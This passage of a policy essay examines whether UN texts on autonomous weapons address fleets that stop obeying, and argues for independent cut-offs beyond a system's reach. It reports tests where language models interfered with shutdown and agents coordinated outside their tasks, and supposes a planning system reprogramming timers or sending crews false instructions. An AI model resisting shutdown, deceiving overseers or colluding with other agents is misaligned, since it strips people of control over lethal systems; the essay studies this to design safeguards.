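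There is some evidence that AI systems can behave as this argument assumes. In tests in 2025 and 2026, including some by Palisade Research, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down, while others did not. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had communicated with one another and acted together outside their assigned task. These results concern software agents, so they cannot show how often a weapon would refuse an order. No weapon in service is publicly known to have deliberately resisted being switched off.

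The danger would come from general systems that assign targets to many weapons or decide which units receive ammunition. A program that only tells tanks from lorries in a small drone cannot plot anything. Armies have not put general systems in command, but they already use general-purpose models in work close to command. US forces, for example, used a chatbot to help identify targets in Iran. The case for precautions therefore depends on how the technology develops as well as on present weapons. A fleet bought in 2027 may still be in service in 2045, with software that its buyers have replaced many times.

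Precautions against a joint defection resemble those against an ordinary shared fault. But unlike a faulty program, a planning system might look for a way round a timer, so the stop mechanism would have to be beyond its reach. If the system could reprogram the timer, order new batteries or send maintenance crews false instructions, the timer would give less protection than a test on faulty drones suggested.

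### What the Geneva texts were written for

Diplomats in Geneva wanted to ensure that people use autonomous weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law (IHL), not to solve the problem of a fleet that no longer obeys. The December 2025 draft states that IHL imposes obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". This is sensible, since machines cannot be punished. But it means that the texts can affect a system that stops obeying only through what people do beforehand, such as limiting its missions, testing it and building in a way to shut it off.

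That approach works well for a commander who might use a weapon recklessly. It helps less once she has lost control of the weapon. If she chose the area carefully, had good reason to trust the drones and ordered them to stop as soon as she heard about the refugees, she may have broken no rule, but the agreed text would still have given her no means of stopping the attacks.

The texts also focus on war. If a fleet stopped obeying during a peacetime exercise and fired on a ferry, safety regulations and human rights law would govern the attack, but IHL, the only law the adopted text refers to, would not. Scharre expected a mass failure to endanger friendly forces above all, but the texts also fit attacks on a country's own soldiers poorly, because the rules on targeting mainly protect civilians and enemies who can no longer fight.

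Nobody would check whether a government had followed the text. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports that Türkiye declared that the report does not require states to share source code or training data, and that France told the preparatory meeting that the technical characteristics of tests still needed discussion. At the same meeting, the United States proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information on how they meet their obligations, and India wanted the group to discuss how states put the agreed elements into practice at home. Such exchanges could spread good designs, but a government with a fault in its fleet would have a strong incentive not to disclose it.

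The text is not binding either, and the November conference produced only a minimal consensus (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A binding text would matter less if every army would build reliable off switches anyway, and there are good reasons to think many would try.

### Do armies need a rule to keep their weapons obedient?

Armies have their own reasons to pay for testing and reliable controls. A fleet that ignores its commanders and attacks refugees wastes ammunition, loses the army public support and may attack the army itself next. Procurement officials can also require more than a treaty does. In March 2026 the peace research institute SIPRI held an event for delegates on buying military AI. According to the event description published by UNODA, procurement is the phase in which armed forces specify requirements for how people and machines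 interact. An army could require an independent cut-off in its next contract without waiting for the Geneva negotiations to finish.

This argument explains why the US directive already has stricter rules on testing and deactivation than the UN texts. But the US Army did not want to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and its Patriots still did so twice. Armies tend to spend less on guarding against failures they don't expect. A second receiver makes every drone heavier and more expensive and gives hackers another possible target, while the failure it guards against may never occur. In wartime, a commander who is short of drones will be tempted to accept the next delivery without the second receiver. Competition adds to the temptation, since an army that believes its enemy has dropped the precaution may fear falling behind.

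An army has strong reasons to prevent attacks on its own troops but weaker reasons to prevent attacks on people in the enemy's country. A common rule would help most in protecting those people. It would also help an army that wanted to keep the precaution, because its engineers could cite an international requirement when somebody proposed removing the second receiver to save money.

A stronger reply from supporters of the Geneva approach is that limits on time, area and munitions help whatever the cause of a failure, so negotiators do not have to predict whether future AI systems will resist shutdown. A drone with one missile and a forty-minute battery is held to those limits whether the cause is a bug, a hacker or a defecting system. This also makes the limits easier to negotiate, since a delegation that regards defection as science fiction can support them as a safeguard against ordinary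 malfunctions.

The reply is right about physical limits, but whether it is right about software limits depends on which part of the software fails. A faulty target recogniser may leave the clock unaffected, so a software timer would still end the mission on time. A hacker or a planning system with access to the whole program could change both the recogniser and the timer. The agreed text does not distinguish between physical and software limits, so a government could comply with a software limit alone. A short addition would close most of that gap, such as a requirement that at least one limit on each mission hold even if the weapon's main computer fails or does not enforce it.

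Testers could then load a drone with a deliberately faulty program, order it to stop and see whether the cut-off worked. During the September session, Türkiye objected that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a learning system, and Pakistan replied that it was not asking for that. Testing the cut-off would avoid this disagreement, because testers would not have to predict what the main program will do. They would only have to show that the drone cannot fire once the separate circuit has opened.

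### No UN text addresses a system that resists

Neither the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons nor the December 2025 draft mentions weapons that resist being stopped, and no published account of the final report mentions a provision on them. The closest provisions in these texts cover unintended engagements, deactivation and changes that a system makes to its own mission. These would matter if a fleet stopped obeying, but the drafters appear to have had malfunctions and poor supervision in mind.

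The expert group could take up the subject under its new mandate. The United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting records an American proposal for subgroups on specific legal or technical issues, and one of these could draft the requirement for an independent cut-off. Delegates could also work through the problem in a workshop like the four UNIDIR ran during the September session, where they worked through combat scenarios and answered questions about IHL. A scenario in which 1,000 drones ignored a stop order would raise different questions, including who in the room had the authority to cut them off and what equipment would carry the signal.
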